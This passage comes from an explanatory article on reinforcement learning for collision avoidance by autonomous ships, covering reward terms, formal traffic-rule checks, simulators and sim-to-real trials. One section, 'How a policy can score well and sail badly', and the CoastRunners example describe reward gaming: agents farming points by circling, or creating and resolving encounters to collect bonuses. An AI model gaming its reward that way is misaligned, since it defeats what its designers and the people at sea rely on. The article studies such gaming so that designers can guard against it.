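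The available actions also limit what the policy can learn. In the preprint, the policy sets a forward acceleration and a turning acceleration. At the maximum turning acceleration, a ship on a steady course needs about 53 seconds to change its heading by 20 degrees. The ship's speed can't fall below 2.5 metres a second, about 5 knots, so the policy can't learn to stop. Krasowski and Althoff's policy instead picks from a fixed list that combines seven accelerations with seven turning rates, which lets another program rule out actions one by one.

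### The seven terms of the reward

The reward in the journal version of Müller and colleagues has seven terms. The preprint had six of them, with these weights:

| Term | When it applies | Weight in the preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Every step, for each metre closer to the goal | +0.0005 |
| Speed | Every step, for each metre per second outside the range 5 to 10 | −0.25 |
| Control effort | Every step, for each radian per second of turning | −1 |
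| Heading | When the ship points away from the goal | New in the journal version |
| Traffic rule | When the ship fulfils or breaks a give-way duty | +3 or −3 |
| Clearance | When the ships come within 900 metres, which ends the run | −3 |
| Arrival | When the ship comes within 250 metres of the goal's centre, which ends the run | +3 |

An arrival reward alone would be a poor training signal, because an untrained policy rarely reaches the goal by chance. Discounting also shrinks the reward, because arrival is far away. The journal version uses 15-second steps. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the 3 points for an arrival 80 steps (20 minutes) ahead are worth about 1.3 when the ship sets out. The progress term gives the policy feedback at every step on whether the ship is getting closer. In the preprint, it adds up to 3 points over 6 kilometres, as much as the reward for arrival.

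The progress term also keeps a ship from earning reward by sailing in circles. Apart from a small effect of discounting, the ship loses as much reward moving away from its goal as it gains moving towards it.

Weights that look reasonable individually can still combine badly. In the preprint, a ship that slows to 4 metres a second is 1 metre a second below the normal range and loses 0.25 points every ten seconds. After two minutes it has lost 3 points, the same as the penalty for coming within 900 metres of the other ship. Yet Rule 8 requires a ship to slow down or stop if necessary to avoid a collision. The journal version reduces the speed weight to 0.05 and uses longer steps, so a ship that slows by the same amount loses 3 points after 15 minutes.

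The revision also weakens the guidance along the way, cutting the reward for progress to 0.0003 a metre while keeping the reward for arrival at 3. The new heading term partly conflicts with the traffic rule. A ship on course for its goal has to turn away from it to give way, so the heading term penalises every proper give-way turn. Its weight must be small enough, relative to the penalty for breaking the rule, that turning still earns more reward overall.

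### A duty as a formula

A program can only score the traffic-rule term if someone has defined exactly when a ship has given way. Müller and colleagues use signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about how measured quantities change over time. They adapted the rules from Krasowski and Althoff's earlier formalisation. On their project page, Müller and colleagues give one structure for all three give-way duties, which in words reads:

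$$\mathbf{G}\Big(\text{encounter persists} \Rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[t_p,\,t_p+t_m]}(\text{visible turn}) \wedge \mathbf{F}_{[t_p,\,t_p+2t_m]}(\text{no collision course})\Big)$$

$\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment of the run", and $\mathbf{F}$ with an interval means "at some moment in this interval". The arrow means "if the left side is true, the right side must be true", and ∧ means "and". So whenever an encounter has lasted for time $t_p$, the ship must make a visible turn within a further $t_m$, and the collision risk must end within $2t_m$.

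Each phrase stands for several geometric tests. An encounter is a crossing if the other ship is in a certain sector relative to own ship, its heading is in a certain range, and own ship's velocity is inside the velocity obstacle. The last test uses a circle of 450 metres around each ship and covers the next 420 seconds. A visible turn is a heading change of at least 20 degrees, to starboard for a crossing or head-on meeting and to either side for overtaking. In the preprint, $t_p$ is 50 seconds and $t_m$ is 70 seconds.

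Take the two ships from the first section, which cross at right angles at 10 knots each and would collide after 24 minutes. For the first 17 minutes the formula has no effect, because the ships are too far apart for the 420-second test. The encounter begins when they are about 1.65 nautical miles apart, seven minutes before the collision. From then on:

- After 50 seconds the encounter counts as persistent.
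- By 120 seconds own ship must have turned at least 20 degrees to starboard.
- By 190 seconds its velocity must have left the velocity obstacle.

The duty has to require both a visible turn and a safe passing distance. If own ship turned instantly at 120 seconds, a 20-degree turn would be visible to the other ship but would leave only about 380 metres between them. Keeping 900 metres clear would take a turn of nearly 50 degrees. Without the requirement for a visible turn, a ship could leave the velocity obstacle through a series of course changes too small for the other ship to notice.

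The formula is narrower than the law because it accepts only a turn. If a ship slowed down and passed safely behind the other, the simulator would still record a violation. The formula requires a turn because another ship's officer can see a change of course more easily than a change of speed. But in a narrow channel with no room to turn, this restriction would wrongly train the policy not to slow down.

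### Learning from a late score

The simulator can check whether the ship has fulfilled its duty only after the time allowed has run out, which is 210 seconds, or 14 steps, in the journal version. Discounting has little effect over that period, because a penalty 14 steps ahead still counts for 87% of its value. It is harder to identify the cause of the penalty. By the time it arrives, the policy has chosen 14 more actions, and the ship may already be back on course with the other vessel behind it. Over many such runs, the learning algorithm has to link the penalty to the failure to turn three minutes earlier rather than to the last movement of the rudder.

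Strictly, the formula covers a whole run, so a program could evaluate it only at the end. Müller and colleagues think a score given that late is much harder to learn from, so they drop the outer "at every moment" and score each encounter as soon as its 210 seconds are over.

A shorter time limit would give faster feedback, but a ship that needs 53 seconds to turn by 20 degrees can't meet a 40-second deadline. A designer who wants earlier feedback has to add a reward for starting a turn, and the policy may then learn to start turns without finishing them.

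### The robustness value

STL also gives a margin, called the robustness value, which is positive if the formula holds and negative if it fails. The calculation starts with the simplest tests. Müller and colleagues rescale each of these to approximate the time a ship would need to change the result. For example, if the other ship is 300 metres on the correct side of a line, dividing by the maximum speed of 15 metres a second gives a value of 20. Without this rescaling, a distance in thousands of metres would outweigh an angle in fractions of a radian.

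The values then combine by fixed rules. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "At every moment" takes the lowest value over time, and "at some moment" takes the highest. A formula with dozens of tests therefore yields one number for a whole voyage. A single bad moment determines that number, which is appropriate for safety, but the number doesn't show how the ship behaved the rest of the time.

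The preprint's reward uses only the sign of this number, so a ship that turned 18 degrees loses the same 3 points as one that ignored the encounter. Using the value itself would help early in training, because a turn of 18 degrees, which is nearly enough, would score better than no turn. But it would also reward turning by 60 degrees where 25 would do. The full value is more useful in testing, where an automated search can look for the encounters with the lowest margin.

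### Compliance without an encounter

In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so a ship that never meets another vessel satisfies every give-way rule. This is vacuous compliance, and the ordinary robustness value does not distinguish it from actually giving way when required.

At the start of the worked encounter, the two ships are 5.7 miles apart and heading for the same point. The 420-second test fails by a wide margin, about 147 on the rescaled measure, so the encounter condition is false. The rule as a whole therefore holds at that moment, with a robustness of more than 140, even though neither ship has done anything yet to avoid the collision.

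Müller and colleagues therefore use a variant of STL that splits the value into input robustness and output robustness. Input robustness measures how far the ships are from an encounter in which the duty applies. Output robustness measures how well the ship carries out the duty once it applies. They also report engagement, the share of scenarios in which the duty applied. The baseline policy's 78.3% compliance, given in the first section, covers only those scenarios, which made up 21% of the total. Compliance rises to 95.7% if scenarios in which the duty never applied are counted as compliant.

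Low engagement can also be a sign of good seamanship. Suppose the officer in the worked encounter turns 30 degrees to starboard after 12 minutes. The ships will pass 0.7 miles apart, outside the 900 metres, so at the seven-minute mark there is no encounter and the formula never applies. The officer took early and substantial action, as Rule 16 requires, but the case counts as vacuous in the statistics. To distinguish good seamanship from luck or pointless detours, someone has to look at the tracks, or at least compare their length with the direct route.

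### How a policy can score well and sail badly

The rule term changed between the versions from a reward or penalty of 3 points to a penalty for violations, and the two designs encourage opposite faults.

If the reward only penalizes breaches of the rules, a policy may learn to turn away from every distant ship so that it never has a duty. This looks like perfect compliance but takes it far off its route or into the way of others. A bonus for each fulfilled duty gives the policy a reason to seek duties out. It could give way, collect 3 points, steer back onto a collision course and give way again. Each cycle takes a little over three minutes, so a run of 1,000 seconds might have room for four or five, which would earn more than progress and arrival together. Müller and colleagues warn in both versions that the policy should neither persistently avoid encounters nor cause them.

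In 2016, a reinforcement-learning agent at OpenAI played *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game in which the player is supposed to finish the race. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course rather than for progress, and OpenAI used that score as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, hitting them repeatedly while its boat caught fire and ran into other boats. On average it scored about 20% more than human players without completing the course. The score was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers wanted, and it matched their aim well only as long as players tried to win.

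A policy can also break a rule because doing so earns more reward. With the preprint's weights, that is seldom the case, since a 50-degree turn held for three minutes loses about a quarter of a point in progress, while a violation loses 3 points. Breaking the rule can earn more when a detour would make the ship run out of time and miss the arrival reward. Suppose the violation penalty and the arrival reward are both 3 points. Far from the goal, after discounting, a penalty in 14 steps counts for 87% of its value and arrival in 80 steps for 45%, so giving way is better. Ten steps from the goal, arrival counts for 90%, and breaking the rule becomes slightly better. The same policy would then give way in open water but break the rule near its destination, where traffic is usually heavier.

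The delay in scoring may add to the problem. A run ends when the ship arrives, so a violation that began less than 210 seconds earlier goes unpunished unless the program checks for unfinished duties at the end. Weaving can also prevent a duty from beginning, because an encounter must first persist for 50 seconds. If own ship's course lies near the edge of the velocity obstacle, a slight weave that takes it outside for a moment every 40 seconds restarts the clock each time. Krasowski and Althoff's method is less vulnerable to this because it predicts from the ships' present courses and speeds whether an encounter will last.

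Krasowski and Althoff's own reward gives 50 points for reaching the goal and deducts 50 for a collision, 25 for running out of time and only 5 for leaving the permitted sea area. A policy that can no longer reach its goal in time could therefore lose fewer points by heading for the boundary. Stopping loses 40 points, almost as many as a collision. Krasowski and Althoff end the run when the ship stops because they see no use for going astern on the open sea, and they restart the policy in a more instructive situation. The same penalty would be dangerous for a ship that ought to stop for a fishing fleet.

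No set of reward weights removes the conflict between following the rules and reaching the destination. When Müller and colleagues trained policies on deliberately difficult encounters, the policies broke fewer rules but reached the goal in only 44 to 47% of ordinary runs, against 75% for the baseline. The people responsible for the ship should decide how much delay they would accept for a given reduction in violations.

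### Rewards based on collision risk

A reward can fall steadily as the danger grows, instead of depending on whether a ship has fulfilled a duty. *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (Heiberg et al., 2022) takes this approach. It uses collision risk theory to build part of the COLREGs into the reward, so that the policy moves gradually from following its path to avoiding other ships. The policy receives feedback at every step instead of only after an encounter ends.

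Krasowski and Althoff's reward contains a related term, which they took from earlier work:

$$r = -\frac{\alpha}{1 + e^{\gamma|\phi|}}\; e^{(\zeta_v v - \zeta_d)\,d}$$

Here $\phi$ is the angle between own ship's heading and the direction of the other ship, $d$ is the distance between the ships, and $v$ is the part of the other ship's velocity along the line between them. The remaining letters are constants. The penalty is greatest for a ship dead ahead and shrinks towards the sides, while $v$ affects how the penalty changes with distance.

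This term does not encode a ship's duties under the rules. It depends on the size of the angle to the other ship but not on the side, so a ship 40 degrees to port counts the same as one 40 degrees to starboard. In a crossing, own ship must hold its course for a ship to port and give way to one to starboard. A policy that turned away from both would score well on this term but break Rule 17 by turning away from the ship to port. In Krasowski and Althoff's simulations, policies trained with the term still frequently broke the rules and collided.

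Those failures count against this formula more than against risk-based rewards in general, since a designer could make the penalty depend on the side. Krasowski and Althoff object more broadly that training only maximises the reward, so even a reward that described the rules perfectly would penalise violations without ruling them out. They therefore restrict the policy's actions.

How a ship moves matters as well as where it goes, and designers can control its movement without relying on the reward alone. In *A COLREGs compliance reinforcement learning approach for USV manoeuvring*, Sonntag, Perrusquía and colleagues (2025) trained policies for unmanned surface vehicles (USVs) and added a feature that smooths the change from one action to the next.

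### What the rules leave to judgement

Krasowski and Althoff allow 60 seconds to establish that an encounter persists, 10 more than in Müller and colleagues' preprint, because they argue that a human operator would need about that long to decide. They set a tolerance of 5 degrees for "nearly reciprocal" courses in a head-on meeting. If the other ship is slightly to port and its heading is 4 degrees from exactly opposite, own ship must turn to starboard. At 6 degrees, the same meeting can become a crossing in which own ship must hold its course. A gust of wind can change a ship's heading by 2 degrees. Rule 14 requires an officer in any doubt to treat the meeting as head-on, but a formula with a sharp boundary gives a definite answer every time, so it never applies that provision.

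The moment when a stand-on vessel must act also has to be defined numerically. Krasowski and Althoff calculate the whole area that the other ship could reach in the next 180 seconds within its limits of speed and acceleration. If the stand-on vessel would enter that area by holding its course and speed, they treat the situation as an emergency. The COLREGs don't define how the vessel should then minimise the risk, so they programmed three responses: steering behind the other ship, turning 90 degrees if the other ship is coming from ahead, or accelerating away if it is coming from behind. They say they can't verify whether these responses minimise the risk. The proof mentioned in their paper's title covers the rules as they formalised them, which don't include a definition of minimising risk.

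Other terms are harder to turn into numbers. Rule 8 requires avoiding action "with due regard to the observance of good seamanship". Rule 2 holds a crew responsible for neglecting any precaution that ordinary seamanship requires, and allows a departure from the rules to avoid immediate danger. An officer may know that fishing boats off a certain coast turn without warning after hauling their nets, and so pass them at twice the usual distance. No rule mentions this, and boats off the next coast behave differently. A policy can learn this only if the simulator includes boats that behave this way and the reward reflects the danger.

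When three ships meet, one may have to turn for one neighbour and hold its course for another. Krasowski and Althoff's version of the rules requires a ship giving way to turn at least 20 degrees and a ship holding its course to turn no more than 10 degrees, so no course satisfies both. They argue that regulators need to resolve such conflicts before autonomous ships can enter commercial service.

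When a ship can't meet its duties to two other ships at once, the reward still determines which duty the policy breaks. If both violations carry a 3-point penalty, the policy will break whichever rule lets it make better progress towards its goal, so which ship it gives way to depends on its destination. Raising one penalty gives that duty priority, but then an engineer has set a priority that no maritime authority has approved. Risk-based rewards cope better, since a program can add up the danger from any number of ships and look for the least dangerous course. That may well be close to what a good officer does, but it gives up the predictability that the two-ship duties exist to provide, because officers on the other ships can't tell what the program has calculated.

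One reply is that human officers also have to interpret these vague words, and they navigate safely even though they disagree about them, so a formula only has to be a reasonable reading of the COLREGs, not the only correct one. Anyone can also read a formula, change a threshold and apply it to records of past voyages, which they can't do with an officer's habits. Krasowski and Althoff make a similar point against planners whose interpretation of the rules is hidden in a cost function.

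The reply is a good answer to the claim that vague rules can't be automated, but it doesn't show that the thresholds are correct. An officer interprets one encounter at a time, can call the other ship by radio, and may have to defend the decision in court. An engineer who chooses 20 degrees and 420 seconds decides in advance how every ship carrying the policy will interpret thousands of encounters, and a poor choice will cause the same error on all of them. Experienced navigators should therefore review the formulas before training starts, using recorded encounters near each threshold to check whether the program assigns the duty they would have recognised on the bridge.

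## Training in simulation and moving to a real vessel

A policy starts training with random weights, so its first actions are little better than chance, and it needs millions of them before it steers well. The policy in *Cross-Platform Control for Autonomous Surface Vehicles via Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* trained for 60 million steps of a tenth of a second each, which took about half an hour in a simulator on one graphics card. On the water, the same training would have taken about 69 days of sailing, with frequent collisions at the start. PPO also discards its experience after each round, so changing the reward would mean collecting all of it again.

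A simulator can also supply information that onboard sensors can't. Sheltraw, Lazouski and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real RL for ASVs using SysID*, trained policies for a BlueBoat, a metre-long vessel with two propellers. During training, the network that predicts future reward received the true forces of wind and water, while the policy received only noisy versions of the boat's sensor measurements. Only the policy runs on the boat, so those forces don't have to be measured at sea.

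The simulator that Cui and colleagues built for their Sim2Sea system moves all its ships in parallel on a graphics processor. In a benchmark, 65,536 simulated vessels each carried out 50 commands in 0.028 seconds, compared with 20 seconds for the slowest setup on an ordinary processor. The benchmark timed only the vessels' motion, and the team used just eight parallel copies of the simulator to compare network designs, so these figures don't show how fast a policy trains.

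### The forces a simulator has to reproduce

Most of these simulators treat the water as a flat surface on which a ship has three degrees of freedom: forward speed $u$ (surge), sideways speed $v$ (sway) and rate of turn $r$ (yaw). Cui and colleagues use an established version, the MMG model:

$$m(\dot{u} - vr) = X_H + X_P + X_R$$
$$m(\dot{v} + ur) = Y_H + Y_P + Y_R$$
$$I_z\,\dot{r} = N_H + N_P + N_R$$

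Here $m$ is the ship's mass, $I_z$ is its resistance to being turned, and a dot means a rate of change. $X$ and $Y$ are forward and sideways forces, and $N$ is a turning moment. The subscripts stand for the hull, propeller and rudder. The terms $vr$ and $ur$ appear because the axes turn with the ship. A ship that turns while moving ahead slides towards the outside of the turn until water pressure on its hull bends its path.

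The hull forces include drag and added mass, which is the extra inertia from water that the hull accelerates along with itself. In *Cross-Platform Control for Autonomous Surface Vehicles via Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, the smallest vessel weighs 5 kilograms and has an added mass of 10 kilograms. With the study's drag coefficients, that vessel loses 63% of its speed within half a second of cutting its thrust, while a passenger vessel of about a tonne takes nine seconds. Merchant ships are far heavier and respond even more slowly.

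Propellers produce less thrust as a boat speeds up. With the coefficients Sheltraw and colleagues measured, the BlueBoat's thrusters lose about 30% of their force at half a metre a second, and they produce roughly half as much force in reverse as they do ahead. The simulator has to include these effects and the delay before a motor reaches the commanded thrust. Current enters the equations through the ship's velocity relative to the water, so a ship without power drifts along with it. Wind force grows with the square of the wind speed relative to the ship.

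Sensor data is always slightly out of date. On Batista and colleagues' waste-collecting catamaran, about a quarter of a second passed between the camera taking an image and the system calculating a bottle's position. At half a metre a second, the boat travelled 12 centimetres in that time, and it had to pass within 15 centimetres of the target. The team therefore stored each target's position in fixed map coordinates, with the time the image was taken, and recalculated its direction from the boat's latest position. They warn that timing errors can look like faults in the controller.

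The three equations leave out rising and falling, rolling and pitching. They also leave out planing, when a fast hull lifts and skims over the water. A designer has to add shallow-water effects such as squat, which makes a moving ship sit deeper. Pitching can matter even when a policy steers only in two dimensions. On the catamaran, pitch of up to 2 degrees and detection errors of up to 10 pixels could shift the estimated position of a bottle 6 metres away by about a metre.

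### The Nomoto model

Cui and colleagues' simulator also offers the simpler Nomoto model, which describes only how a ship turns. In its first-order form, with $\delta$ as the rudder angle, it is

$$T\dot{r} + r = K\delta$$

$K$ determines how fast the ship eventually turns for a given rudder angle, and $T$ determines how long it takes to reach that rate. Suppose $K$ is 0.05 per second, $T$ is 20 seconds, and the rudder is set to 10 degrees. The ship turns only 1 degree in the first ten seconds but 20 degrees in the first minute. If the rudder then returns to the middle, the ship swings another 9 or 10 degrees before it steadies. A policy that doesn't allow for this will turn the ship too far, then too far the other way when it corrects.

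The Nomoto model leaves out the ship's sideways slide, its loss of speed in a turn and the propeller. Its two constants apply to only one speed and one loading. The model is adequate for small course changes at steady speed, but unsuitable for docking, where sideways motion matters most, and doubtful for a hard turn to avoid a collision.

### Fitting the simulator to the boat

The coefficients in these equations traditionally come from towing tanks or detailed flow calculations, which are expensive, so researchers often pick a hull that others have already measured. *AI on the Water* (Alam, Sudha and Somayajula, 2023) simulated the KRISO container ship partly because its coefficients were readily available. *Variational Autoencoders for exteroceptive perception in reinforcement learning-based collision avoidance* (2024) simulated a supply ship in a calm sea. Such choices are reasonable for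 comparing algorithms, but the owner of a particular ship may not find published coefficients for it.

Sheltraw and colleagues tried a cheaper method. They calculated the added mass from a computer model of the hull and recorded a few short runs on open water, including one ahead, one astern and one differential turn. Only drag slows the boat when it coasts, so they could calculate the drag coefficients from the recording. Thrust equals drag at a steady speed, so they could also calculate the loss of thrust. The team then replayed the recorded motor commands in the simulator while a search algorithm adjusted nine coefficients, each by at most 30%, until the simulated motion matched the recordings.

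Researchers tested the resulting policies on a river in calm weather, running each policy three times along a path and four times holding position.

| Simulator used for training | Error along a path | Error holding position | Heading error holding position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients calculated from the recordings | 0.42 m | 1.07 m | 17.3° |
| Coefficients then adjusted in the simulator | 0.42 m | 0.39 m | 10.4° |
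| Coefficients adjusted to a zigzag run only | 2.91 m | 0.57 m | 12.7° |
| Adjusted as in the second row, with different randomisation | 0.55 m | 0.64 m | 10.7° |

The policy based on the zigzag run missed a turn and became unstable. It had earned about as much reward in training as the others, so training reward did not predict the failure. The adjustment made little difference to following a path but a large difference to holding position, where the boat has to counter the current at low speed.

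Five of the nine coefficients ended up almost exactly at the 30% limit, so a wider limit might have led to larger adjustments. The adjusted values probably compensate for errors elsewhere in the simulator as well as describing the boat. This is useful in conditions like those in the recordings, but the values may be wrong at higher speeds or with a heavier load.

### Domain randomisation in Sim2Sea

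Fitting can't settle what changes from day to day, such as the current. For this, designers use domain randomisation: they vary the simulator's physics, sensors and delays during training so that the policy tolerates error in any one of them. Cui and colleagues add small disturbances to the observations and commands, and change the current in every run:

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{current}} = A\,f(t)\,\mathbf{d}_{\text{main}} + \epsilon\,\mathbf{d}_{\text{random}}(t)$$

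At the start of each run, the simulator draws a main direction $\mathbf{d}_{\text{main}}$ and a peak strength $A$. The factor $f(t)$ then varies between 0.8 and 1, and the last term adds a small random disturbance of size $\epsilon$. Cui and colleagues keep the main direction fixed because, they note, currents near the shore often keep their direction for short periods.

The formula for the current depends on time but not on place, so the current is the same across the whole map. Near a real harbour, the water may be slack behind the breakwater while a current runs across the entrance. A ship going in would meet a sudden change in current where it has the least room, and training with this model doesn't prepare it for that.

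The policy selects one of 18 headings, roughly 20 degrees apart, and a conventional feedback controller works the rudder and throttle. As on the docking ferry, that controller makes up for some of the simulator's errors.

One of the network's two branches is a transformer, a type of network that relates the entries in a sequence to one another. It reads a series of past observations, each containing the ship's own state, its goal and a summary of nearby hazards. To produce the summary, the program treats each obstacle as a hill and combines the slopes at the ship's position, so the input has the same length regardless of the number of obstacles. Combining the slopes loses information. For example, two ships at equal distances to port and starboard produce opposite slopes, which cancel if the program adds them.

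The other branch can make up for this loss because its input is an overhead view of the surroundings built from radar, AIS and the chart. Before the policy chooses a heading, the system also rules out any that would lead to imminent collision (discussed in a later section).

### Results on the two simulated maps

On the coastal map, the ship passes a coast and rectangular fish-farming areas that it must not enter. On the port map, it goes through a gap in a breakwater to reach an anchorage. A run fails if the ship collides or doesn't arrive within 600 steps on the coastal map or 750 on the port map.

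Cui and colleagues compared Sim2Sea with the velocity-obstacle planner and two other learned policies. One policy was rewarded for staying close to the headings that a velocity-obstacle method recommends. The other was penalized for a small CPA or TCPA and received a fixed bonus for actions that comply with the COLREGs.

| Method | Coast: success | Coast: average steps | Port: success | Port: average steps |
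|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sim2Sea | 93% | 500 | 90% | 343 |
| Policy with COLREGs reward | 83% | 587 | 77% | 467 |
| Policy with velocity-obstacle reward | 77% | 558 | 47% | 356 |
| Velocity-obstacle planner | 70% | 488 | 67% | 314 |

The policy with the COLREGs reward used an average of 587 of the 600 steps allowed on the coastal map. Some of its failures there may therefore have been late arrivals, which the success rate doesn't distinguish from collisions. Cui and colleagues trained each learned method three times and describe ten test runs per scenario. If that means ten for each trained policy, Sim2Sea succeeded in 28 of 30 runs (93%) and the other policy in 25 (83%), a difference of three runs. A later section works out how much confidence to place in such results.

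Sim2Sea's reward, as Cui and colleagues describe it, favours progress and arrival and penalises collisions, delay and getting too close to obstacles. It contains no term for the COLREGs. The success rates therefore measure arrival without a collision, and a policy could score well while passing ahead of ships it should give way to.

### The trial on a 17-ton vessel

Cui and colleagues then ran the policy, without further training, on a 17-ton unmanned vessel with twin water jets. The vessel can reach 32 knots, but its speed was fixed at 10 knots for the trial. The policy chose a heading once a second. A qualified operator stayed in the cabin and could switch to manual control at any time.

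The coastlines and static obstacles, including the breakwater the vessel steered around, came from the simulation map. The team converted satellite positions into the map's coordinates and placed the vessel at a standard starting point. The breakwater was not physically there. The system detected real ships nearby through AIS. The vessel also carried radar to detect ships and obstacles that don't broadcast, and cameras to help the operator monitor the surroundings.

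Virtual obstacles are a sensible way to begin, since hitting one does no damage. Cui and colleagues report smooth tracks without collisions, and believe the trial is the first success of its kind on a vessel of this size. It provides evidence that a policy trained only in simulation can direct a real hull of this size, with its inertia, delays and positioning errors, in the wind and current present during the trial.

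The trial is much weaker evidence about harbours. A virtual breakwater doesn't alter the current or hide a fishing boat from radar, as a real one can. The policy had also trained on the same maps, so the trial tested it with a new hull but not in new surroundings. The speed was fixed at 10 knots, so the policy didn't have to decide when to slow down, and the vessel's behaviour at higher speeds wasn't tested. Cui and colleagues published tracks for the two scenarios but didn't report the number of runs, the success rate or how close any real ship came.

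### Two ways the policy failed on the water

The same trial included two weakened versions of the policy, and the one trained without domain randomisation followed an oscillating track. Cui and colleagues conclude that it had fitted the simulator's ideal dynamics too closely and couldn't cope with real disturbances. A difference in timing would be enough to cause the oscillation. If the real vessel responds later than the simulated one, the policy orders too much turn, overshoots and has to steer back.

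The version without past observations steered erratically and collided, presumably with the virtual obstacles. Cui and colleagues conclude that a policy which reacts only to its present observation can't control a vessel with so much inertia. In the Nomoto example, the ship keeps swinging after the rudder returns to the middle, so a policy needs more than the ship's present heading to stop the turn in time. It also needs to distinguish the effect of a current from that of its own steering.

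Their conclusion is probably too broad. The policy that Batista and colleagues trained has no memory, yet in normal conditions it brought a real catamaran within 15 centimetres of all 15 targets. Its inputs already include the rate of turn, the sideways speed and the previous thruster commands. A network that remembers past observations is another way to obtain this information, and it may be the only practical one on a vessel that takes many seconds to respond.

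### Other transfers to real vessels

Most earlier examples were small, such as the spherical robot in a tank and the wind-powered boat in a basin that Cui and colleagues mention. The 2026 trials are more demanding, but all except Sim2Sea still use boats that a few people can carry.

| Study | Vessel | Task on the water | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 17 tons | Reach a goal among virtual obstacles and real ships | Smooth tracks without collisions; no success rate |
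| Batista and colleagues | 36 kg | Pass within 15 cm of a point 3 to 9 m away | 15 of 15 in normal conditions |
| *Cross-Platform Control for Autonomous Surface Vehicles via Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* | 22 kg and 5 kg | Follow a rounded rectangle at 0.6 m/s | Average position error of 4.0 cm on both |
| Sheltraw and colleagues | About 1 m long | Follow a path; hold position in a river | Errors of 0.42 m and 0.39 m |

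Batista and colleagues provide the most informative comparison because they ran the same 210 trials in simulation and on the water. They trained the policy in one simulator and tested it in a second with independently written physics, which can reveal whether a policy relies on quirks of the first. In normal conditions, the boat missed by an average of 2 centimetres in the second simulator and 4 centimetres on the water. With real camera detections, it collected 35 of 40 floating bottles by itself. The other five drifted out of the test area, and an operator steered the boat to them.

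A controller that is accurate in simulation can be much less accurate on the water. In *Cross-Platform Control for Autonomous Surface Vehicles via Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, model predictive control had an average position error of 0.33 centimetres in an ideal simulation, where its model was perfect, and more than 4 centimetres on each of the two real boats. It outperformed the adaptive policy in that simulation but not on the boats.

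None of these transfers tested unfamiliar geography with real obstacles. *OGR-MARL* (2026), a simulation study in which unmanned vessels pursue a target together, suggests that such geography is a separate difficulty. Its policies performed worse when the researchers moved them, without retraining, to a map of Xiazhimen in China with traffic informed by AIS data. The researchers attribute the drop to factors including curved coastlines, irregular port layouts, irregularly moving cargo ships and different starting positions. A simulator can vary these factors. *ASVSim (AirSim for Surface Vehicles)* generates random port-like waterways with different widths and bends, because policies trained in only a few places tend to do poorly elsewhere.

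### The limits of randomisation

Randomisation prepares a policy only for the kinds of error that the designer thought to vary. On Batista and colleagues' catamaran, a limit on how fast commands can change means that the motors take up to two seconds to go from full astern to full ahead. The team trained one policy in a simulator that left out this limit but kept all the usual randomisation. On the water, this policy swung from side to side, used about twice the energy and reached only 11 of 15 targets. With an added delay of a tenth of a second in the position data, it reached 9.

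Their main policy, trained with the limit, tolerated much larger errors of other kinds. The strength of the thrusters had varied by at most 10% in training, yet the policy still reached 14 of 15 targets on the water when the team halved the commands to the right thruster. It reached every target with a 5.2-kilogram load placed 20 centimetres off centre, although it used 28% more energy. Leaving out the limit did more harm than these larger disturbances because the real boat then responded later than the simulated one. The remedy was to measure the signal that reached the motors and add the limit to the simulator. Randomising the thrusters' strength more widely would not have added that lag.

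Varying everything widely in simulation can also make a policy too cautious. Suppose a ship needs 30 seconds to begin a turn when empty and 60 when loaded. A policy that can't tell which applies has to start every turn as if the ship were loaded, which is about 150 metres too early for an empty ship at 10 knots. Sheltraw and colleagues warn about this problem and recommend reserving heavy randomisation for wind, water and other effects that nobody can measure in advance.

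The team's test of whether more randomisation is worse is less clear than it looks in the table. The policy in the last row trained with variations of up to 30% in some coefficients, compared with 10% for the better policy, but only 2.6% in the loss of thrust, which was too little. The team blames this uneven distribution for the worse result. With three or four runs per task, the result is a reason to be careful about where to randomise, but weak evidence that more randomisation is always worse.

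*Cross-Platform Control for Autonomous Surface Vehicles via Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* measured more directly how much accuracy a policy loses when it trains on a wider range of vessels. On the 5-kilogram boat, a policy without memory had an average position error of 5.3 centimetres when trained on variations of that boat and 9.5 centimetres when trained on the full range of vessels. On the 22-kilogram boat, the two figures were almost equal.

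The study's adaptive policy also trained on the full range, but it could identify the kind of vessel it was controlling. In the first phase of training, it received nine numbers describing the simulated vessel's acceleration, drag and turning behaviour, and one part of the network condensed them into a code. In the second phase, a network with memory learned to estimate that code from the boat's recent movements and commands. The adaptive policy reduced the error to 4.0 centimetres on both boats.

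For a ship whose loading changes from voyage to voyage, a policy that estimates the conditions and adapts to them is better than one cautious policy for all conditions. But the policy can estimate an effect only after the ship has begun to respond to it, and a crosscurrent may not affect a ship entering a harbour until its bow is already between the breakwaters.

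## When conditions differ from those in training

A deployed policy encounters conditions that were not in its simulator. Some are present from the first day, such as a harbour missing from the training maps. Others develop during a voyage, such as when the wind rises or a sensor fails. All are forms of distributional shift, but they lead to wrong actions in different ways, and a policy that copes with one can fail badly under another.

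Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, divide each step of the interaction between a policy and its surroundings into five parts. A shift occurs when at least one of them changes. For a ship, the parts might change as follows:

| Part of the interaction | Example of a change at sea |
|---|---|
| Starting situations | A new port, or denser traffic than in training |
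| Observation mechanism | Sensor noise, a lost AIS signal, a false position |
| Policy implementation | A version of the network compressed for a smaller computer |
| Transition dynamics (how the situation develops after an action) | Current, a heavier cargo, a target ship that turns unexpectedly |
| Reward mechanism | A new speed limit that the training reward didn't include |

The team tested three learning algorithms, including PPO, in gridworlds, which are small test problems where a policy moves from square to square. Different algorithms coped best depending on which part had changed. Gridworlds are a poor guide to which algorithm suits a ship, but the result supports the team's main recommendation that anyone who calls a policy robust should state what changed and whether it changed before or during use. None of the published studies they selected for comparison had tested a change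 in the observation mechanism or the policy implementation.

In ship research, too, Wu and colleagues found that most learned methods for avoiding moving traffic still assume idealised conditions, such as identical vessels or perfect perception.

### Changes in the sea and the ship

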